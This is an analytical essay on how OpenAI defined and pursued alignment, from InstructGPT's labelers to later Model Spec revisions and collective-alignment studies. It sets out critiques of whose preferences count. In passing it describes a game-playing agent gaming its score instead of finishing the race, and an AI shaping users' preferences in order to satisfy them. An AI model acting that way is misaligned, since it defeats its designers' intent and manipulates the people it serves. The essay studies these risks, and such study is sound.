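Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI reports that dozens of employees have contributed text, that departments including legal and communications give input, and that a broad group from across the company approves the final version. Much of the company now does the job that InstructGPT's researchers did through their instructions and chat room. OpenAI also takes suggestions from outside, but outsiders don't vote on the result. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully match the Model Spec, which usually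 describes behavior the company hopes to reach within about three months.

### Asking a thousand people

OpenAI began testing its rules on the public in pilot studies with about 1,000 people. These studies influenced some of the changes it announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). That August, it reported a fuller test in *Collective alignment* (2025).

About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to read English but could explain their choices in their native language. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ. For every prompt, they ranked four answers and gave their reasons. A language model had written three of the answers to represent different views of the ideal response.

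The task resembled the InstructGPT labelers' job, but participants ranked answers by their own preferences instead of a company's instructions. OpenAI also used their rankings differently, to look for faults in the Model Spec. It gave a language model the Model Spec, had it rank the same answers, and compared its rankings with the participants'. When the model was GPT-5 Thinking, the rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

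Eighty percent is higher than the 73 percent agreement among InstructGPT's labelers, even though these prompts were chosen because people might disagree about them. But answers written to represent different views may be easier to rank than several attempts by one model. OpenAI also acknowledges a circularity, since the model doing the ranking had itself learned from data on human preferences. It could agree with participants because the Model Spec reflects their views or because it had already learned what people tend to like. Having the same model rank the answers without the Model Spec would have helped to separate these two explanations.

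The researchers turned disagreements into proposals in two ways. In the first, a reasoning model suggested new wording and kept the changes that made the ranking model agree more closely with the participants. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. For example, only the second method showed that participants would want the model to detect indirect signs of suicidal intent, but it would be too slow for a much larger group.

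OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI revised its guidance on political content but did not adopt participants' wish for politically tailored content or erotica for adults. The rankings couldn't reflect OpenAI's reasons for declining. A person judging one persuasive message doesn't see the effect of a campaign sending a million, each written for its recipient, and participants hadn't been asked to weigh erotica against children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot. Among OpenAI's usage rules, *Political campaigning restrictions* likewise prohibits individualized campaign messages for distribution, even if a person reviews them first.

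These are good reasons, but they show how little power the participants had. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt a change the higher that change would go in the ranking of instructions. The public therefore has the least say over the rules that users can't override, which matter most to anyone who disagrees with them. OpenAI also didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

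### Two of the authors on values

Rankings don't show why people prefer an answer, and at least two InstructGPT co-authors have since worked on this problem. Ryan Lowe left OpenAI and, with Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman, wrote *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They had a language model interview 500 Americans about the values behind their views on three divisive prompts, one of them about abortion. Participants then judged which values were wiser in a given situation. About 89 percent felt well represented by the process. That is encouraging, but people can feel this way about a process that would change a model very little, and Lowe and his co-authors did not train one in this paper.

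Sandhini Agarwal stayed at OpenAI and worked on the collective alignment study. She also co-authored a follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which published the criteria that participants in that study used to judge answers. Participants rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. After removing unusable entries, the researchers had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

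Some of the criteria conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user wants it, and another is that it should include the relevant Islamic context. A shorter version of the dataset, which keeps up to four highly rated and compatible criteria per prompt, includes neither. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

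In the full version, the researchers score an answer by adding up the criteria it meets. Each criterion counts for its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, it counts for 10. If one participant adds a criterion that nobody else sees and rates it 10, it also counts for 10. InstructGPT's loss did not account for how strongly people felt, and this formula may weight it rather heavily. The researchers say there is no single correct way to combine such preferences.

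To test the scores, they had 982 people rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. People preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60 percent of the time, whether or not they had taken part in the original study. The scores predicted the group's average ranking better, matching it on about three quarters of pairs.

On the answers from the original study, however, the full set of criteria matched the group's order on only 61 percent of pairs. The model that applied the Model Spec to those prompts had agreed with people about 80 percent of the time. The two figures may have been measured slightly differently, and the scoring formula is crude. Still, OpenAI's document is unlikely to describe these people's preferences better than their own criteria do, so the model's agreement with people probably came partly from what it had already learned about human preferences.

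### The position in late 2026

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human intentions and values to judge well in situations their instructions don't cover. In 2022, its researchers were careful not to claim alignment with human values, but OpenAI now wants models to apply such values, and it chose the five itself.

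Two of the additions deal with gaps in how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection explains how a model should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to work out what a person wants, whereas InstructGPT's labelers had only the prompt. The value of care includes attention to the circumstances of those affected, which could cover people who never use the model, such as someone who receives an email it wrote.

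The division of authority is much the same as before. OpenAI sets the boundaries in the Model Spec, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

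## Outside critiques of this notion of alignment, and the replies

Critics outside OpenAI have objected that the labelers' role was unclear, that "alignment" was too strong a word, that preferences are the wrong target, and that the people affected had no say. Some discuss InstructGPT directly, while others criticize the general method. The details of the project answer much of this criticism, but not the objection that the people affected had no say, because OpenAI made the model its customers' default on the day it published the research.

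### What the labelers' judgments were for

Suppose a labeler considers a joke about a politician harmless and an OpenAI researcher considers it harmful. Whether the researcher should overrule the labeler depends on why OpenAI asked for the labeler's opinion. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto describes three possible reasons, called extension, evidence and authority.

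Under extension, labelers stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case, so a labeler who disagrees with the researcher about the joke has made a mistake. Under evidence, labelers know something the designers don't, such as the correct dose of a medicine or what a community finds acceptable, so their disagreement gives the researcher a reason to reconsider. Under authority, the labelers' decision counts because of who they are, as a legislature's vote does. The researcher may still think the joke is harmful but should accept the decision.

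Coyne finds it implausible that a lone contractor has this kind of authority. A group of labelers might gain it if they were a random or representative sample of the public and the company agreed to be bound by them.

Each reason calls for a different way of choosing labelers, instructing them, checking their work and combining their answers. Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension, mainly because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and screened for labelers who agreed with them. The table applies the test to more of the project.

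| Choice | What OpenAI did | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Favored candidates who ranked outputs and flagged sensitive text as the researchers did | Extension |
| | Asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could identify | Evidence |
| Instructions | Wrote detailed rules and answered questions about hard cases | Extension |
| | Told labelers to infer what the customer wanted and to skip tasks beyond their expertise | Evidence |
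| Validation | Measured how often labelers agreed with each other | Extension, or evidence about facts |
| | Had unscreened labelers judge the finished models | Evidence about other people's preferences |
| Aggregation | Fitted one score to everyone's rankings, usually with one labeler per comparison | Extension |

Most of these choices fit extension, and none fits authority. OpenAI didn't draw its labelers at random from the public or promise to accept their verdicts. It came closest to giving them authority when it told them, in borderline cases, to ask which output they would rather receive. Coyne allows that someone simply asked for a preference may be exercising authority rather than reporting a fact, but OpenAI's researchers wrote the question and could discard the answers.

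The case for treating labelers' judgments as evidence of what customers wanted is stronger than Coyne suggests. What a customer wanted from a prompt doesn't depend on what the researchers would have liked, so a labeler's guess about it is evidence. That evidence is weak, because the labeler saw only the prompt and a researcher could have guessed just as well. The test with held-out labelers also makes little sense if OpenAI wanted only to reproduce its researchers' judgments, since it would then have had no reason to care what unscreened strangers preferred.

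Coyne finds a minor case of "self-defeat" in the screening test, meaning that OpenAI made choices that worked against each other. The examples are the task of flagging sensitive text and the question about which groups' sensitive speech candidates could identify, which both suggest that OpenAI wanted people with independent knowledge. The flagging task is a poor example, because the researchers had labeled the text themselves and scored candidates on agreement with those labels, which is extension.

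The question about groups is a fairer example. Coyne accepts that designers can, without contradiction, want their model to follow a community's judgment instead of their own. Ouyang and colleagues say they were looking for labelers who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, which sounds like that kind of wish. But the agreement tests worked against it, because a candidate who knew better than the researchers what people in Dhaka find insulting would have lost points for disagreeing with them.

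Another criticism is fragmentation, in which vague instructions lead labelers to answer different questions. Coyne quotes OpenAI's instruction to make sure outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" and argues that a labeler couldn't tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or a personal view. This may partly explain why labelers in such projects often disagree.

All 19 respondents to OpenAI's survey found the instructions clear, but this is a weak reply because two people can each be sure of a different reading. A stronger reply is that OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other only about 73 percent of the time in the earlier summarization project, almost exactly the rate for InstructGPT's training labelers, even though the researchers presumably knew whose standard they were applying. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but it suggests that confusion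 about the labelers' role wasn't the main cause of disagreement. The quoted line also comes from the instructions for the final evaluations, not those for the training data.

Coyne calls concerns about representation "simply misplaced" when labelers are extending the researchers' judgment. If InstructGPT's labelers were doing this, the common complaint that forty contractors don't represent humanity is misdirected, because a more diverse team that had learned to give the researchers' answers would have given the same ones. The better question is whether OpenAI should have used labelers this way at all.

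For many tasks, OpenAI probably should have treated its labelers as an extension of its own judgment. Coyne argues that a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks to people, which supports this approach for matters of style. Extension also makes it clear that the company is responsible when the model does harm, whereas a company that appeals to its labelers' expertise or representativeness can shift some of the blame to them. These arguments are convincing for most of InstructGPT's prompts, which asked for stories, lists, rewrites and the like.

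The replies are less convincing for the few prompts about contested matters. Coyne recommends relying on authority for political controversies and on evidence about community standards for offensiveness, with separate data and training for each quality. OpenAI had some of this data, because labelers marked each output for invented facts, opinions, moral judgments and several kinds of offensive content, but it trained the reward model only on the overall rankings. Using separate scores would also have required deciding how much each should count, which Coyne leaves open.

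### Whether "alignment" meant anything definite

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, compare "alignment" to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a word that people with different aims can all support because it has no fixed meaning. Whoever gives such a word a practical meaning gains power by doing so. Almost nobody objects to AI that is aligned with human values as long as the values are left unspecified, but a developer who writes labeling instructions and hires labelers has to decide which values to use, and whose.

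The essay's lead author, Hannah Rose Kirk, later led the PRISM study. The essay draws on a survey of research on learning from human feedback that she and four colleagues published the same year. Ouyang and colleagues thank two of the essay's other authors, Bertie Vidgen and Paul Röttger, for giving OpenAI feedback on InstructGPT.

Kirk and colleagues propose that developers answer two questions about any set of human judgments. The first is whether labelers judge something broad, such as which output is better, or something specific, such as honesty. The second is whether the developer defines that quality in detail or lets labelers interpret it. Kirk and colleagues classify OpenAI's summarization projects as broad but closely defined, because labelers chose the best summary under rules about what made one good. They classify Anthropic's early assistant as specific but loosely defined, because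 labelers decided for themselves what counted as helpful and harmless.

InstructGPT doesn't fit entirely into one category. Its final evaluations used three specific criteria with written definitions, but labelers then had to combine everything into one ranking of overall quality, and the reward model learned from similarly broad rankings.

The criticism that "alignment" is an empty term applies less to InstructGPT than to most projects. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this and praise OpenAI's researchers for explaining how they, the labelers and the company influenced the preferences in the model. The InstructGPT paper's problem is that it gives the word several meanings. It describes an aligned model as one that acts on the user's intention and is helpful, honest and harmless, but in practice the researchers mainly measured how much labelers liked the model's outputs.

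Ouyang and colleagues connect the first two meanings by counting truthfulness and the avoidance of harm among a user's "implicit intentions". That is reasonable for a parent who asks about the Moon landing and would be annoyed by a false answer. It fails for someone who asks for the most biased text possible and has no implicit wish for a harmless answer. In that case the model can't both satisfy the user and be harmless, and InstructGPT usually did what the user asked.

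How much InstructGPT improved on GPT-3 also depends on the meaning.

| Meaning of "aligned" | Result for InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Follows the user's intention | Less often failed to attempt the right task, and more often obeyed explicit constraints |
| Truthful | Invented information in 21 percent of outputs, against 41 percent, on tasks that should have used only the text supplied |
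| Harmless: toxicity | About 25 percent fewer toxic outputs when told to be respectful; no clear improvement without that instruction |
| Harmless: bias | No significant improvement on two standard tests |

Anyone who heard only that InstructGPT was "more aligned" would probably have expected it to be less biased, and by these tests it wasn't.

Paul Christiano, who co-authored the InstructGPT paper and had left OpenAI by the time it appeared, uses a narrower definition that avoids some of this confusion. He told the podcast AXRP (2021) that by alignment he means intent alignment, which an AI has if it is "trying to do what you want it to do". The AI doesn't have to succeed, and the person doesn't have to want something good. Under this definition, an assistant that tries to book the flight you asked for but gets the date wrong is aligned but incompetent, and it is still aligned if you need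 the flight to escape from the police.

By this definition, InstructGPT was a clear improvement on GPT-3, which often didn't attempt the task at all, a failure OpenAI had labelers record. The complaint that OpenAI hadn't captured human values also fails under this definition, because the researchers had explicitly declined to claim that they had.

The narrow definition has two weaknesses as a defense of InstructGPT. Labelers saw only the model's text, so they could judge its output but not what, if anything, it was trying to do. More seriously, the definition separates alignment from ethics but doesn't settle who "you" is, and therefore whose wishes count. If a customer builds a chatbot to talk people out of canceling a subscription, the customer and the end user want opposite things, and a model can't try to do both.

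### Whether preferences are the right target

Gabriel, whom OpenAI's researchers cite on this question, considers several targets for alignment and finds faults in each. Following instructions literally goes wrong even in simple settings. For example, a program trained to maximize its score in a boat-racing game circled to collect points and never finished the race. Following intentions avoids such mistakes, but people can be misinformed or intend harm.

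Preferences that an AI infers from behavior have other problems. Many different sets of preferences can explain the same behavior, and people make choices in emergencies too rarely for those choices to reveal much. People who have had few opportunities may also learn to want less than they deserve. If the AI instead considers what a person would want if rational and well informed, it corrects for factual errors, but such a person can still want to hurt someone. A person's interests are a safer guide, but following them can still be wrong, since stealing may be in a person's interest.

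Gabriel therefore prefers moral principles that combine these targets, such as John Stuart Mill's rule that people may act as they wish unless they harm others. In its final evaluations of InstructGPT, OpenAI used a somewhat similar principle, usually ranking harmlessness above helpfulness, but it hadn't trained the model to follow such a principle.

It was fair of OpenAI's researchers to choose inferred intention for simplicity in a first attempt. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues for values as the eventual goal, but grants that alignment with instructions and intentions may be "an important stepping stone".

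Aiming directly at values would also have been difficult. A labeler told only to prefer what the AI morally ought to say would have had to supply the whole moral theory. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, co-written by Ryan Lowe, who had co-led the InstructGPT team, objects that Gabriel defines values too vaguely to build on. It proposes a narrower definition, in which values are the criteria people use in making choices, apart from those that are only a means to something else. Researchers can ask people about such criteria.

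Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, go further and deny that preferences are basic. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, often while they are choosing. People can't always put two options on one scale, and they change their minds. A recorded preference also means little unless we know what question the person was answering. Most users may say they would enjoy a model that writes out copyrighted stories, but the same people might say no if asked whether the model should do it, all things considered.

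Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align an AI with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant. They think the people affected should negotiate these standards. A good assistant would respect a person's right to make hard choices, and might refuse to help with a plan made in anger to hurt someone.

This criticism is milder on InstructGPT than it first appears. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can work for limited tasks, such as buying groceries or solving math homework, where people readily trade one quality against another. They also argue that OpenAI misdescribed its method. In their view, the labelers were judging whether outputs met criteria such as truthfulness, not reporting what they would personally enjoy. The training therefore in effect taught the model standards for an assistant, and the rankings served as data about those standards.

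OpenAI's instructions partly support this reading, because they told labelers to imagine a customer assistant. The reading works well when one answer contains an error or insults someone. It works less well when two competent stories about a bear and a seal differ only in charm, because the labeler has no written standard for choosing between them and has to go by taste. Nearly half of the customers' prompts in the reward model's data asked the model to generate text. InstructGPT probably learned OpenAI's standards where the instructions were specific and the labelers' taste where they weren't.

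Another worry is that an AI could satisfy people's preferences by changing them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that the preferences people reveal through their choices are not enough for robust alignment, partly because preferences adapt to circumstances. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form their preferences partly through interacting with AI, so measuring whether those preferences are satisfied can't show whether a system respects its users or has shaped what they want.

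InstructGPT's training gave the model little incentive to do this. The model answered one prompt, received one score, and moved on to an unrelated prompt, so changing what the user would ask for next did not raise its score. The worry applies much more to systems that companies train on users' continued engagement, as Chai Research did in 2023.

### Whether the method works for any values

OpenAI's researchers said they were demonstrating a method for aligning a model with a chosen group, without claiming to have chosen the right one. On this view, most objections to the forty labelers don't count against the method, because another developer could use it with different people.

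The reply assumes that the method is neutral between values. Gabriel calls a similar assumption the "simple thesis": engineers can solve the technical problem first and load in whatever values they like later. He doubts it because reinforcement learning trains a system to maximize a total. That suits moral theories that aim to produce the most good, such as utilitarianism, but it suits rights less well, because a right is supposed to hold even when violating it would do more good overall.

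Suppose a developer wants a model never to reveal a private person's home address. If labelers rank every answer that contains an address last, the reward model will learn to give such answers low scores. But the address only lowers the score, so an answer that contains one may still outscore the alternatives if it is good enough in other ways. With enough examples this might almost never happen, which could be sufficient in practice. Gabriel says it remains to be seen how difficult rights will be to guarantee.

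InstructGPT provides no evidence about whether its method can train a model to follow a rule without exception, since its researchers didn't try to do that. They showed that the method can teach a model what one group of people tends to prefer. Another group's preferences would probably be no harder to teach, but a group that cared most about absolute prohibitions might need to train the model with more than a score.

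### Who had the right to decide

Gabriel argues that because people can reasonably disagree about morality, even someone who had found the correct moral theory would be imposing it on others by building it into a powerful technology. He looks instead for fair ways to choose principles. Developers could start from what different cultures already share, such as basic human rights, ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or position in society, or let people decide through discussion and voting.

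OpenAI used none of these procedures for InstructGPT. Its researchers wrote the rules and hired the people who applied them.

Some critics are more concerned with results. Coyne cites *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2023 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, for the point that unrepresentative labelers tend to produce models with unrepresentative views, especially on politics. This complaint differs from Gabriel's because a model could match public opinion by luck even if nobody had consulted the public, and a properly elected panel could make choices that most people dislike.

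Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also see a problem with counting everyone equally. If most labelers don't notice a certain kind of insult, those who do will be outvoted, even though they may understand the harm best. The researchers suggest choosing labelers from among the people most affected. InstructGPT's labeling process made the problem worse because usually only one labeler judged each comparison, so a labeler who would have noticed the insult might never have seen it.

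The best practical defense of OpenAI's approach is that a small, closely supervised team produced good data. OpenAI had good reason to believe this after its 2019 project, when loosely supervised labelers rewarded summaries that copied the original. But this only justifies close supervision, because OpenAI could have supervised a more representative panel just as closely, or had outsiders help write the rules that its own team applied.

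OpenAI could probably have afforded to have a second labeler judge every comparison. Training the largest InstructGPT model with PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations per second), less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues say that the whole effort, including data collection, cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on training GPT-3. The researchers' time may have been scarcer than money, since they had to answer every new labeler's questions.

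The defense that InstructGPT was a demonstration is convincing for the research, since testing whether a model can learn the preferences of forty contractors doesn't require a public mandate. It is much less convincing for the product. Customers could go back to GPT-3, but the end users of their products generally couldn't, and neither could someone who received an email the model had written.

Companies make most decisions about their products without a vote, and few people would want a public consultation on how a model should write advertisements. The objection that the people affected had no say is strong only for the small share of requests that involve contested values. For those requests, none of the replies answers it, because they all concern the quality of the work or the modesty of the claims, and neither gives the people affected any influence.

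### Text without a visible author

Lodoen and Orchard argue that RLHF has persuasive effects that users can't see. They use the media scholar Ian Bogost's idea of procedural rhetoric, persuasion through rules and processes rather than words or pictures. For example, anyone who fills in an online form that offers only "Mr." and "Mrs." has to go along with an unstated assumption about people.

Similarly, each time a chatbot answers in a certain kind of English, it implies a standard for how people should write, and the standard looks neutral because no author is visible. Lodoen and Orchard worry especially about students, who may adopt a voice and a point of view that aren't their own and gradually lose the ability to express themselves.

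Human choices certainly shaped InstructGPT's style. For example, its researchers suspected that the advice on humility made the model hedge. A user who asked about the pumpkin and the cannonball might have concluded from the evasive answer that the question was difficult.

The argument about effects on users is weaker because it is theoretical, with no measurements of whether anyone's writing or beliefs changed. GPT-3 had also learned a great deal about standard English from the internet before any labeler was involved. Lodoen and Orchard write that OpenAI selected annotators who agreed with each other 76 percent of the time, but InstructGPT's screening measured agreement with the researchers. This matters for their argument because selecting for agreement among labelers would preserve whatever standard they happened to share, while selecting for agreement with the researchers passes on the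 researchers' standard.

OpenAI can reply that it disclosed a good deal about InstructGPT's labelers, their instructions and the researchers' own influence. Most of the critics rely on these disclosures, and it would be unfair to judge InstructGPT more harshly than later models just because OpenAI published more about it.

But the disclosures mainly reached other researchers. Someone using a product built on the API might not have known that it contained an OpenAI language model, and had no particular reason to look for the appendix describing who had ranked the model's answers.
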